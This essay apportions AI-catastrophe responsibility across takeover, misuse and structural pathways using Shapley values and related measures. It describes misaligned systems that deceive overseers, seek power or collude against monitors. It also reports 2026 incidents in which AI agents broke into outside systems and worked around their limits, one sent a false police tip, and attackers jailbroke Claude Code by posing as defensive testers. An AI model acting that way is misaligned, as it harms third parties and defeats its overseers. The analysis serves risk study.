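# How the choice of catastrophe pathway changes the apportionment of AI risk

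## Three pathways to an AI catastrophe and what it means to divide responsibility

An AI catastrophe is a harm to a whole society or to all of humanity, up to and including extinction, that artificial intelligence helps cause. Researchers who worry about such a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen, but most of their scenarios follow one of three pathways. In a takeover, a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend) gains control against the wishes of its developer and of people generally. In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm. Structural risk is harm that arises from competition or the interaction of many actors, and that no single actor could have prevented by acting differently.

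Each pathway involves different parties, so responsibility is divided differently in each. If a company trains a system that seizes control, much of the responsibility falls on the company. If a terrorist group causes the catastrophe with help from that company's model, the group shares the responsibility, and perhaps so do a government that failed to police it and rival companies whose models would have served just as well. If the catastrophe grows out of a race among several companies and states, each can blame the others, and each may be right that it could not have stopped the race alone. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about an AI company and still attribute different shares of the total risk to it, because they expect the catastrophe to come by different pathways.

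### How the three pathways became separate

By the late 2010s most writers on AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious motives. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both categories focus attention on the last step of a causal chain, the person who abused the technology or the system that failed, when the chain is often much longer. They illustrate this with the European railway network before the First World War. Mobilisation ran on interlocking timetables, so a state had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but still contested reading, this helped turn a crisis into a general war, even though the railways worked as designed and nobody misused them.

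Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the structural view from the misuse and accident views by the change one imagines making. Someone thinking about misuse imagines removing the malicious person's motive or access, and someone thinking about accidents imagines a more careful engineer. In both cases, a change in one agent could substantially reduce the chance of harm. The structural view starts from situations in which the risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did.

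Zwetsloot and Dafoe's clearest AI example of structural risk is nuclear deterrence. A state feels safe from a first strike as long as enough of its own missiles and submarines would survive to retaliate. If AI became so much better at processing surveillance data that a rival could track those missiles and submarines, the state would have reason to fear losing them. In a crisis, it would then be under pressure to escalate first, even if its motives were purely defensive. The war that followed need not involve any AI system. They add that it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

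Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a new division of AI risk into four areas, mainly according to who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, such as a hacker who gets an AI system to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Mistakes have no adversary. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the dynamics among many people, organisations or AI systems.

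The old category of accidents has split into mistakes and misalignment, and the difference matters for responsibility. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, works well against mistakes, and Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Takeover is a narrower category within misalignment, since a system can act against its developer's intent without gaining control of anything. As an example of misalignment, Shah and colleagues describe a system that gives its overseers confident answers that withstand scrutiny but that the system in some sense knows are false. (They use "know" broadly enough to include a learned, instinctive bias.) This would become a takeover if the overseers relied on those answers, gave the system more of the company's research and computing, and then could not take back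 control of them.

The pathways overlap. Shah and colleagues call their areas neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and mention a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) gives misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competition separate risk functions because they depend on different things. A system's autonomy appears in the function for misalignment but not in the one for misuse, because a system can amplify a person's abilities without doing much by itself. But competition can weaken safeguards and organisational failures can widen access, so the paper also joins the four in a combined function, which it presents as a placeholder. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a category defined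 by how important the structural causes are would have vague boundaries.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although early commentary had blamed the car's vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, at a time when the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. An inquiry that treats the crash as an accident ends with the engineers, while one that treats it as structural reaches the executive, the market and the regulator. Much of the dispute over who would be responsible for an AI catastrophe likewise depends on how the catastrophe is classified.

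### Sorting harms by who is accountable

Zwetsloot and Dafoe sorted risks by cause, and Shah and colleagues by the kind of remedy. Critch and Russell (2023) sort them by accountability in *TASRA*, a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI. They borrow a method from safety engineers, who start from the failure they want to avoid and branch on yes-or-no questions until every possibility is covered. Here the failure is societal-scale harm caused by AI technology.

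Critch and Russell first ask whether a unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If no such group is, they classify the harm as Type 1, diffusion of responsibility. A real example is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than a trillion dollars in US stock market value within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage. They also describe a fictional "production web" of automated companies that slowly stops serving human needs.

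If a unified group does exist, the type of harm depends on what the group expected and wanted. If the creators did not expect a major impact on society, the harm is Type 2, "bigger than expected". For example, a company generates a large body of artificial hate speech to train its filters, and the collection leaks. If they expected a major impact but not a substantial risk, the harm is Type 3, "worse than expected", such as a popular email assistant that learns to make its users anxious because anxious users accept more of its suggestions. If they foresaw the risk and went ahead for profit or influence, without intending harm, it is Type 4, wilful indifference. If they intended harm, it is Type 5, weaponisation by criminals, or Type 6, weaponisation by states.

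This tree has no separate branch for takeover. A company whose system seizes control would fall under Type 2 if it thought the system unimportant, Type 3 if it expected great benefits, and Type 4 if it saw the danger and carried on. The same training run could fall under any of the three types, depending on the company's state of mind.

Misuse also fits the tree awkwardly because the questions are all about an AI system's creators, and in the typical misuse scenario someone else is the wrongdoer. Under Type 5, Critch and Russell mention an algorithm for piloting delivery drones that someone repurposes to carry explosives. The company that wrote the algorithm intended no harm, so read literally, the case fits Type 2 just as well, where they list the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype. The tree sorts harms by the kind of accountability involved, which helps in deciding where to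 look for a remedy, but it leaves open how a developer and a criminal should divide responsibility for a harm that needed both of them.

### Three senses of responsibility

Critch and Russell write about responsibility in three senses: causal contribution, blame, and the duty to prevent harm. They first ask who made the technology. In their conclusion, they write that for some harms no single party may qualify as "blameworthy". In discussing oversight, they worry about a harmful path that no individual company might be responsible for preventing.

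An actor's causal contribution is the effect of its conduct on the outcome, or on the outcome's probability, regardless of what the actor knew or intended. Blame also depends on what the actor knew or intended. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* illustrates the difference with a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets. None of them knows which one. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The man with the live bullets caused the death and the other nine did not, but each of the ten bears the same blame, one tenth, given what he knew when he fired. Blame in this technical sense is causal responsibility averaged over the possibilities that the agent considered likely.

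It can be fairer to judge blame by what the agent ought to have known. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. His blame is zero relative to what he believed, but high relative to what he ought to have known if the medical literature documents the side effect well and he never checked. An AI developer that releases a dangerous model could be in either position, depending on which tests a competent developer would have run. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and available alternatives out of their definitions, and say that a moral verdict needs both.

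The names of the pathways already imply something about blame, so they need to be used with care. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, wrote that "accident" sounds to him like an accusation when applied to a product, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

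Duty concerns what an actor should do from now on, so a government that has never trained a model may have a strong duty to prevent an AI catastrophe, because only it can pass the laws. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds), asked 272 experts to rate actors' responsibility for various risks on a five-point scale, and the paper explains its choice of actors by differences in "governance responsibility". These ratings do not divide responsibility among the actors, since every actor could score five. Shah and colleagues also appeal to something close to duty when they exclude structural risks from their paper on the grounds that such risks often need new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. Even if a developer cannot easily address these risks, it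 could still have contributed a good deal to the race.

An actor's shares of the causal contribution, the blame and the duty can differ completely, so a figure such as "a 30 per cent share" means little unless the reader knows which of the three it measures. From here on, an actor's share means its share of the causal contribution unless the sentence names blame or duty.

### Three ways to measure a causal contribution

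Even causal contribution can be measured in competing ways. Chockler and Halpern use the example of an election in which eleven people vote and Mr. B beats Mr. G. How much each of Mr. B's voters contributed to his victory depends on whether he won 11–0 or 6–5.

The but-for test is the oldest and simplest measure. It measures whether the outcome would still have happened, or how much less often, if one actor had behaved differently. In a 6–5 vote for Mr. B, any one of the six could have reversed the result by switching, so each scores 1. In an 11–0 vote, no single voter could have, so each scores 0, and by this test no one contributed to Mr. B's win.

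Chockler and Halpern's measure, the degree of responsibility, fixes this. It equals 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the actor in question. In an 11–0 vote, five other voters would have to switch, making it 6–5, before the choice of any voter left in the majority became decisive. So k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and each of the six majority voters has a degree of responsibility of 1. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, concedes that the definition is naive and suggests an alternative, 1/2^k, under which each voter at 11–0 would score only 1/32.

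The Shapley value comes from economics. As *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) recounts, its original purpose was to split a financial surplus fairly among producers who had earned it together. Let the actors join one at a time, in a random order, and credit each with whatever its arrival adds. An actor's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order. With n actors, and v(S) for what a group S achieves by itself, actor i receives

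$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

In the election, let v(S) be 1 if the votes that the members of S actually cast are enough to elect Mr. B when everyone else opposes him, and 0 otherwise. At 11–0, the sixth voter to arrive secures the win. All eleven are equally likely to arrive sixth, so each receives 1/11. At 6–5, all six of Mr. B's supporters must be present for him to win. Whichever of them arrives last gets the credit, so each receives 1/6, and the five who voted for Mr. G receive nothing.

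| Measure | Each winning voter at 11–0 | Sum | Each winning voter at 6–5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 11/6 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 1/11 | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

Only the Shapley values sum to one, so only they are shares of a whole. Halpern says that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". Chockler and Halpern suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for it, and note that it is 1 both for the only voter in a 1–0 election and for each of the hundred winning voters in a 100–99 election. The Shapley values for these voters are 1 and 1/100. The other two measures are still useful. Someone deciding whether to act wants to know what difference the act will make, which is a but-for question. Legal liability does not have to be divided into shares of a whole either. Under the American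 doctrine of joint and several liability, which Chockler and Halpern mention, a victim can recover the full damages from one of two wrongdoers if the other cannot pay.

The election is a simplified case, with identical voters and a certain result. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, work through a case with unequal actors and chance. Two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking might not have stopped either car, so the probability of a crash would have been 0.2 if only the first had braked, 0.6 if only the second had, and 0.12 if both had. On the but-for test, the first car's failure to brake added 0.8 to the probability of a crash and the second's added 0.4. These sum to 1.2, which is more than the total probability of 1. The Shapley values are 0.64 and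 0.24, which sum to 0.88, the part of the risk that the two cars could have removed between them. The first car, which was more likely to stop if it braked, has the larger value.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021) proves that no method can satisfy four reasonable conditions at once, including that the shares sum to the whole and that agents have the right incentive to perform well. One also has to decide what absent actors do. In the election they vote the other way, and in Mu and Najib's crash example the cars do their best to avoid the crash. The choice is much less obvious for an AI company. If it had stayed out of the field, its researchers might have left AI altogether or joined a rival, and its share depends heavily on which of these one assumes.

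The choice of measure matters most for structural risk. By definition, changing one actor's conduct would not have prevented a structural harm, so the but-for test puts every actor's contribution at or near zero, whatever the facts of the case. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a hundred fishermen on a lake where ten overfishing is enough to wipe out the stock. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each overfishes, and the fish die out. No single fisherman made a difference, but together they caused the collapse. Friedenberg and Halpern first assess the group's blame, which shrinks if the fishermen had no practical way to coordinate (if no two of them shared a language, for instance), and then divide it by Shapley value. The same method can divide causal contribution, in which case each fisherman would bear one hundredth. Anyone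 who says that a company bears no responsibility for an AI race because the race would have gone on without it is relying on the but-for test. They may have good reasons to use that test, but their conclusion comes largely from choosing it.

Any measure of responsibility has to be applied to one pathway at a time. A developer's conditional share for a pathway is the part of the responsibility it would bear if the catastrophe came by that pathway. The pathway weight is the probability that a catastrophe, if one happens, comes by that pathway. The developer's overall share is the average of its conditional shares, weighted by those probabilities, so an estimate of it can be wrong about what the developer would have contributed to each kind of catastrophe or about how likely each kind is.

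## Takeover by the leading developer's system: the case for concentrating responsibility

In a takeover, an AI system commits the harmful acts, and a company made that system. This is the basis for placing most of the responsibility on the leading developer, the company with the most capable system at the time. A developer that reaches the same capability some months later is a follower. The strength of the case depends on how a takeover would happen and how closely the followers trail the leader.

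### How a takeover could happen

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives a step-by-step account in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He argues that the following could all come true by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents, systems that make plans and carry them out.
2. There are strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned agents are much harder to build than misaligned agents that still look attractive to deploy.
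4. Some of the misaligned agents seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. The problem grows until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

Power helps with almost any goal, so almost any misaligned agent has a reason to acquire money, computing capacity and influence, and to avoid being switched off.

The leading developer largely controls the middle steps of this pathway. It trains the agent, judges whether the evidence of alignment is good enough, and decides whether to use it. Customers, investors and rivals create the incentives beforehand, and the pressure of a race may leave the developer less free than it looks. Whether anyone then stops a power-seeking agent depends partly on governments and network defenders.

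In *What failure looks like*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the stereotype of AI catastrophe as a powerful, malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. He thinks this is probably wrong. In one of his alternatives, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, much as competition does in economies and ecosystems. These patterns can come to dominate a system and then cause a sudden breakdown. His talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world where many AI systems are already at work. Humans find this world hard to follow because the systems think very quickly and have seen far more data about their domains than any person has, and because people have begun to automate even the work of understanding a domain and applying AI to it.

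Neither account requires the dangerous system to be the first or only one of its kind. Carlsmith writes of "some such misaligned systems", and Christiano starts from many of them. Putting the responsibility on the leading developer therefore requires a separate argument.

### Why the leader would bear most of it

To take control against general resistance, an AI system has to overcome the people and other AI systems that try to stop it. As capabilities rise, the most capable system will normally be the first able to do this. If a takeover happens soon after it becomes possible, the system that takes over is therefore probably the leading developer's.

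The leader also chose the system's training data, rewards, tests, and safeguards, and the work it does inside the company. Internal use matters because a takeover could begin before any release. A company that has its newest system write code and run experiments gives that system access to a great deal of computing power before any customer has used it and perhaps before any regulator has examined it. This kind of use is growing. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public system that OpenAI rates "High" for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, and that the company extended its monitoring as a result.

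Unlike misuse, a takeover also involves no malicious user who shares the responsibility. The system's users may only have given it ordinary work. A government may have neglected to regulate the company, but it did not train the system.

These points about causal contribution apply only partly to blame. The developer has less excuse for ignorance than anyone else, since it holds the training records and can test the system as much as it likes. But on Carlsmith's account, a misaligned agent can look attractive to deploy, so even a company that tested carefully might see nothing wrong. That company would deserve less blame than a careless one for the same harm.

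The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the first system able to take control will be the one that does. The system must also be misaligned in a way that leads it to seek power. A careful leader might bring its system safely past the dangerous level of capability, and a careless follower might then reach that level a few months later with an unsafe one. The leader's share therefore depends on what the follower would do.

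### What would happen if the leader stopped

Suppose there are two developers. The chance of a takeover is 10 per cent whether only the leader builds advanced systems or both do, because the leader's system comes first and either takes control or stays under its developer's control and protects everyone against the follower's system. If the leader stopped, the follower would carry on and create a risk of *f* per cent.

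With two developers, the Shapley value averages over only two orders of joining. If the leader joins first, it adds 10 points and the follower adds nothing. If the follower joins first, it adds *f* points and the leader adds the remaining 10 − *f*. So

$$\phi_{\text{leader}}=\frac{10+(10-f)}{2}=10-\frac{f}{2},\qquad \phi_{\text{follower}}=\frac{f+0}{2}=\frac{f}{2}.$$

These are expected contributions, measured in percentage points of catastrophe probability, and they always sum to 10. Under the but-for test, the leader's contribution is instead 10 − *f*, the amount by which the risk would fall if it alone stopped, and the follower's is zero at any value of *f*.

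| Follower's risk if the leader stops (*f*) | Leader's Shapley value | Follower's Shapley value | Leader's but-for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 14 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

At *f* = 0 nobody else could build such a system, and the leader bears the whole risk on either measure. At *f* = 8 the leader still has 60 per cent of the responsibility by Shapley value, although its stopping would remove only 2 points of risk. If the follower is as dangerous as the leader, the two split the risk equally, and the leader can truthfully say that its own withdrawal would change nothing. (Developers make the same marginal-risk argument about misuse.)

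The last row describes a follower much less careful than the leader. In this case, the leader's withdrawal would make the world more dangerous, and a company that considers itself the most careful can use that to justify staying in front. The reasoning is valid if *f* is above 10. But *f* describes a situation nobody can observe, and the company estimating it has an interest in a high estimate.

Real leaders have several followers. If there are *m* followers, any one of which would create the same risk *f* in the leader's absence, the leader's Shapley value is 10 − *fm*/(*m* + 1). This falls as *m* grows because the leader is less likely to be the first to join. At *f* = 8, a leader with one follower has 6 points. With three followers, it has 4 points and each follower has 2, so the leader still has twice as much as any other company but no longer has the majority. The leader's but-for contribution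 is 2 points however many followers there are.

The case for concentration therefore rests on the size of *f*, which depends on how soon the followers would catch up, how careful they would be, and what everyone else would do with the time gained. A lead of several years might be enough for governments to pass laws or for researchers to find better alignment methods, but a few weeks almost certainly would not be.

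### How far ahead the leader is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines many benchmark results into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

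These figures make the lead look less stable than it was because they include cases where a company replaced its own best model with a better one. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models also lists 17 changes up to June 2026, counting Claude 3 Opus itself, but only nine moved the record from one company to another. Going by release dates, OpenAI held the record for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, including three unbroken periods of six to seven months. Google's two periods lasted 16 and 23 days. The number of changes between companies has since risen, and Globaia, a website that charts AI progress from Epoch's data, counts 12 since GPT-4, with the record now at 174 points.

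OpenAI held the top score for long periods, but its rivals were close behind. In July 2026 the four highest-scoring models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, were within 1.5 points of one another. The record had been rising by about 14 points a year, so that gap equaled roughly five weeks of progress. It was also smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, which was about 3 points either way for the top model. The best models from Google and Meta were some 8 points lower. Models with openly published weights are further back but also keep up fairly well. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts their average lag since January 2026 at four months, up from three months in an earlier estimate.

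On this evidence the follower usually arrives within months, which suggests a fairly high *f*, though there are some reasons to think *f* is lower than the index implies.

The index is an imperfect guide to who leads. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may report their most flattering results, though it runs its own evaluations to limit the second problem. Different models also lead on different tests. In the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model is ahead on most tests of coding and science, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon does better on a test of business workflows. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beats Fable 5.2 on another test of agents. None of these tests measures a system's ability to take control. The system that matters for a takeover may also be unreleased. *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, published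 by Boston 25 News, recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of its researchers' safety concerns.

The followers' measured delay reflects what they gain from the leader's work. They can see which products succeed, read what the leader publishes and hire people who worked there. If the leader had stopped early, they might have needed much longer. AI systems that speed up AI research could also turn a lead of weeks into a much larger one, if the leader has the best such systems and keeps them to itself. Both effects would lower *f* and raise the leader's share, but nobody knows by how much.

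Turnover also makes responsibility more dispersed before a catastrophe than after it, because nobody knows who will be in the lead when a system first becomes able to take control. If there are two companies and one has an 80 per cent chance of leading at that moment, its expected contribution at *f* = 8 is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 5.6 points, and its rival's is 4.4. Even at *f* = 0, where a takeover would be entirely the leader's doing, the expected split is only 8 to 2.

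### Unauthorised actions in 2026

Since July 2026, four companies have acknowledged that their systems acted on outside computers without authorisation during research or tests. These incidents are some evidence on whether the hazard comes from the leading developer or from every company near the frontier.

OpenAI's case was the largest. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that, during an evaluation, about 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, between 8 and 13 July and ran code on 41 of its production workers. OpenAI attributed this to misaligned behaviour. It also conceded that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have led it to respond sooner. Those signs bear on blame in the same way as the medical literature in Chockler and Halpern's example of a doctor who never checked it. By late September, OpenAI had notified more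 than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. According to Boston 25 News, its agents had also used several US government websites in unexpected ways, though OpenAI found no sign of a compromise.

Anthropic's systems breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In October the company disclosed a smaller episode from 18 July, in which its Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police.

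In August Meta confirmed that one of its models, which The Information identified as Muse Spark 1.1, had breached another company during a cybersecurity test and changed that company's internal systems. In September Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini had broken into three companies. Until then, Google had been one of the few leading developers with no such lapse. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes the breaches to a configuration error by Google's testing partner.

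In a later case, agents in a test run by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, began trying to break into Epoch AI's website on 20 October, and the firm suspended its tests on 2 November, according to GeekWeek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

Systems behind the leader also act outside their authority. Muse Spark 1.1 scored about 8 points below the record when it came out in July 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly 20 points below the record at the time of its false tip, about level with the best model of December 2024. If systems that far behind the frontier act this way, a follower's system will probably do so too once it reaches the leader's current capability, which is evidence for a high *f*.

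The severity was less evenly spread. Tom's Guide distinguishes OpenAI's agents, which actively worked around the limits on them, from the other three companies' systems, which were in tests that someone had misconfigured and left connected to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level in July, so the difference between their cases is unlikely to mean that the hazard grows with capability and is greatest at the front. It may come from how each company trains and contains its agents, or from how thoroughly each one searched its records. The accounts of these incidents also come largely from the companies themselves, for whom a misconfigured test is a less embarrassing explanation than a misaligned model.

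The configuration errors complicate the claim that the developer alone chose the safeguards. Meta blamed Irregular, an independent testing firm it works with, and Google's case also involved a partner. In such cases the outside tester also contributes to the harm, although the developer chose the tester and supplied the system.

None of these cases was an attempted takeover. According to Tom's Guide, the agents at Hugging Face were trying to succeed at the tasks they had been given, which is some way short of Carlsmith's fourth step, in which systems seek power over people in high-impact ways. Boston 25 News notes that critics attribute many of the incidents to lax security at the companies. That explanation leaves the responsibility with the developers but makes the incidents weaker evidence about takeover. The incidents do show that several companies could not reliably confine systems much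 weaker than the one a takeover would need.

### Stolen weights

Someone could steal the leader's most capable system by copying its weights. The thief would then decide which safeguards to keep and what the system does. Two of the reasons for holding the leader responsible would no longer apply, which seems to support moving responsibility away from the leader.

The possibility of theft reduces the leader's share of responsibility only slightly. Suppose the leader's own use of its system creates a 10 per cent risk of takeover, and a thief who runs a copy with weaker safeguards raises the total to 14 per cent. If the leader joins first, it adds 10 points and the thief adds 4. If the thief joins first, it adds nothing, because there is no system to steal, and the leader then adds all 14. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 12 points for the leader and 2 for the thief. The leader's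 share falls from all of the risk to about 86 per cent, but its expected contribution rises from 10 points to 12.

Theft also affects what should count towards *f*. A follower that has stolen the leader's weights is only weeks behind, but it wouldn't have the system if the leader had never built it. Since *f* estimates what would have happened without the leader, it should exclude risk that depends on the leader's work. The same applies, to a lesser degree, to a follower that trains its model on the outputs of the leader's.

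The thief may deserve a far larger share of the blame than 2 points in 14, particularly if it removed the safeguards knowing what they were for. If the thief wanted to cause mass harm, the case is misuse, even though the weights came from the leader.

### Takeovers involving several developers' systems

The two-developer calculation assumed that the follower adds no risk while the leader is active. That assumption looks doubtful on Christiano's account, in which many systems are at work when humans lose control. The follower's system might be independently dangerous, or the two systems might be dangerous mainly in combination, for example if each company relies on its own system to watch the other's and the systems cooperate with each other instead.

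| How the risks combine | Leader alone | Follower alone | Both | Leader's Shapley value | Follower's Shapley value | Leader's but-for contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower redundant while the leader is active | 10 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Independent risks | 10 | 8 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 7.6 | 9.2 |
| Risk mainly from the combination | 4 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

If the risks are independent, the probability that neither system takes over is 0.9 × 0.92, or 82.8 per cent, so the total risk is 17.2 per cent. The leader's share is 56 per cent, slightly less than before, but if the leader stopped, the total would now fall by more than half. The excuse that another developer would have created the risk anyway is much weaker when that developer is already adding its own risk.

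The leader has the same Shapley value in the first and last rows, 6 points out of 10, but its withdrawal would remove 2 points of risk in the first row and 8 in the last. Someone who wants to know whom to persuade or regulate would miss this difference by looking at the Shapley values alone.

A takeover by many systems also weakens the link between leadership and responsibility. If humans lose control because AI systems already run much of the economy, a company's contribution depends on how many of those systems it supplied and what they were trusted with, and the company with the most systems in use may not be at the top of the index. The many firms and governments that put those systems in charge would also have contributed by choosing to depend on AI they could not understand, whereas nobody outside the leading company chose how it trained its best model.

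## Misuse by many actors: the case for dispersing responsibility

In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin applies the term "misuse" to any catastrophe caused mainly by human decisions, including wars and worldwide dictatorships as well as terrorism. In the near term he worries most about biological weapons and cyberattacks, because AI's contribution to them is mostly software, the potential damage is high, and the means to carry them out spread easily. These attacks also involve many people besides the developer, so they make the best case for dispersing responsibility.

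### Why the developer's part can look small

Most of the blame falls on the attacker, because only the attacker wants the harm. Everyone else in the chain, including the company that trained the model, would have preferred to avoid it and may have spent money trying to prevent it.

An attack also needs things that a model cannot provide. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, divides creating a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model can give advice at every stage, and OpenAI tests whether its models can order precursor materials over the internet. But somebody still has to sell the materials and somebody has to do the laboratory work, and governments decide how strictly to control both. A nuclear weapon requires even more from other people. OpenAI lists fissile material, specialised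 equipment and classified expertise among the obstacles to making one.

Another company may also come between the developer and the attacker, because many firms build products on someone else's model. These deployers decide who can use the product and whether anyone monitors it for abuse.

Finally, an attacker refused by one company's model may get help from another's, so a developer can argue that its own model made no difference.

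### One attacker and several capable models

Suppose an attack needs one malicious user and any one of *n* capable models. Let the user and the *n* developers join in a random order, as the Shapley value requires. The user completes the attack unless the user happens to come first of all *n* + 1 actors. If the user does come first, the next developer to arrive completes it. So

$$\phi_{\text{user}}=\frac{n}{n+1},\qquad \phi_{\text{developer}}=\frac{1}{n(n+1)}.$$

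| Capable models (*n*) | User | Each developer | All developers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 10 | 91% | 0.9% | 9% |

An extra model reduces each developer's share because more developers divide the responsibility and because the developers as a group have less of it. Going from one model to four cuts the first developer's share to a tenth of what it was. The but-for test gives developers even less. With two or more models, it gives each developer zero and the user 1. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility also gives the user 1, but it gives each of four developers 1/4, because the other three models would have to be removed before the attack depended on the remaining one.

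### Whom to count

The 5 per cent figure assumes that the user and the four developers are the only actors. A different list of actors gives very different results for the same attack.

| Actors counted, with four capable models | User | Each developer | Each other actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers only | not counted | 25% | none |
| User and developers | 80% | 5% | none |
| Also one supplier the attack cannot do without | 46.7% | 1.7% | 46.7% |
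| Also four suppliers, any one of whom would do | 71.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Also a separate deployer for each model | 59.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

An indispensable supplier has the same share as the attacker and cuts the developers' shares by two thirds. The same would be true of a government if competent policing would certainly have stopped the attack, since its failure to act would then be as necessary as the attacker's decision. These shares measure causal contribution, so a negligent police force can have the same share as a mass murderer without being equally to blame. Deployers, by contrast, take most of their share from the user and barely change the developers' shares.

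The widest gap is between the first two rows. Leaving out the user raises each developer's share from 5 to 25 per cent, and it isn't obvious at first why anybody would leave out the one person who meant to do it. The reason is that malicious people may not be scarce. Suppose there are *m* people who would carry out the attack if they could, any one of whom would be enough. Each developer's share is then

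$$\phi_{\text{developer}}=\frac{m}{n(m+n)}.$$

With four models and one potential attacker, each developer's share of the risk is 5 per cent. The share rises to 12.5 per cent with four potential attackers and 24 per cent with a hundred. Counting only the developers therefore amounts to assuming an unlimited supply of attackers, so that removing any one of them changes nothing.

Whether it is reasonable to disperse responsibility depends on the attack. Few organisations could run a long campaign against a well-defended government, so the attacker's decision matters a great deal there. If a model allowed anyone with an undergraduate science degree to make a pathogen, there would be many more potential attackers, and the model's availability would account for most of the risk. The actual attacker would be no less guilty because other would-be attackers existed.

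### When investigators know which model the attacker used

The calculation also gives a developer the same share whether or not the attacker used its model. That seems wrong when investigators know which model the attacker used.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations. A few of the attempts succeeded. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked innocent and told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of decision points.

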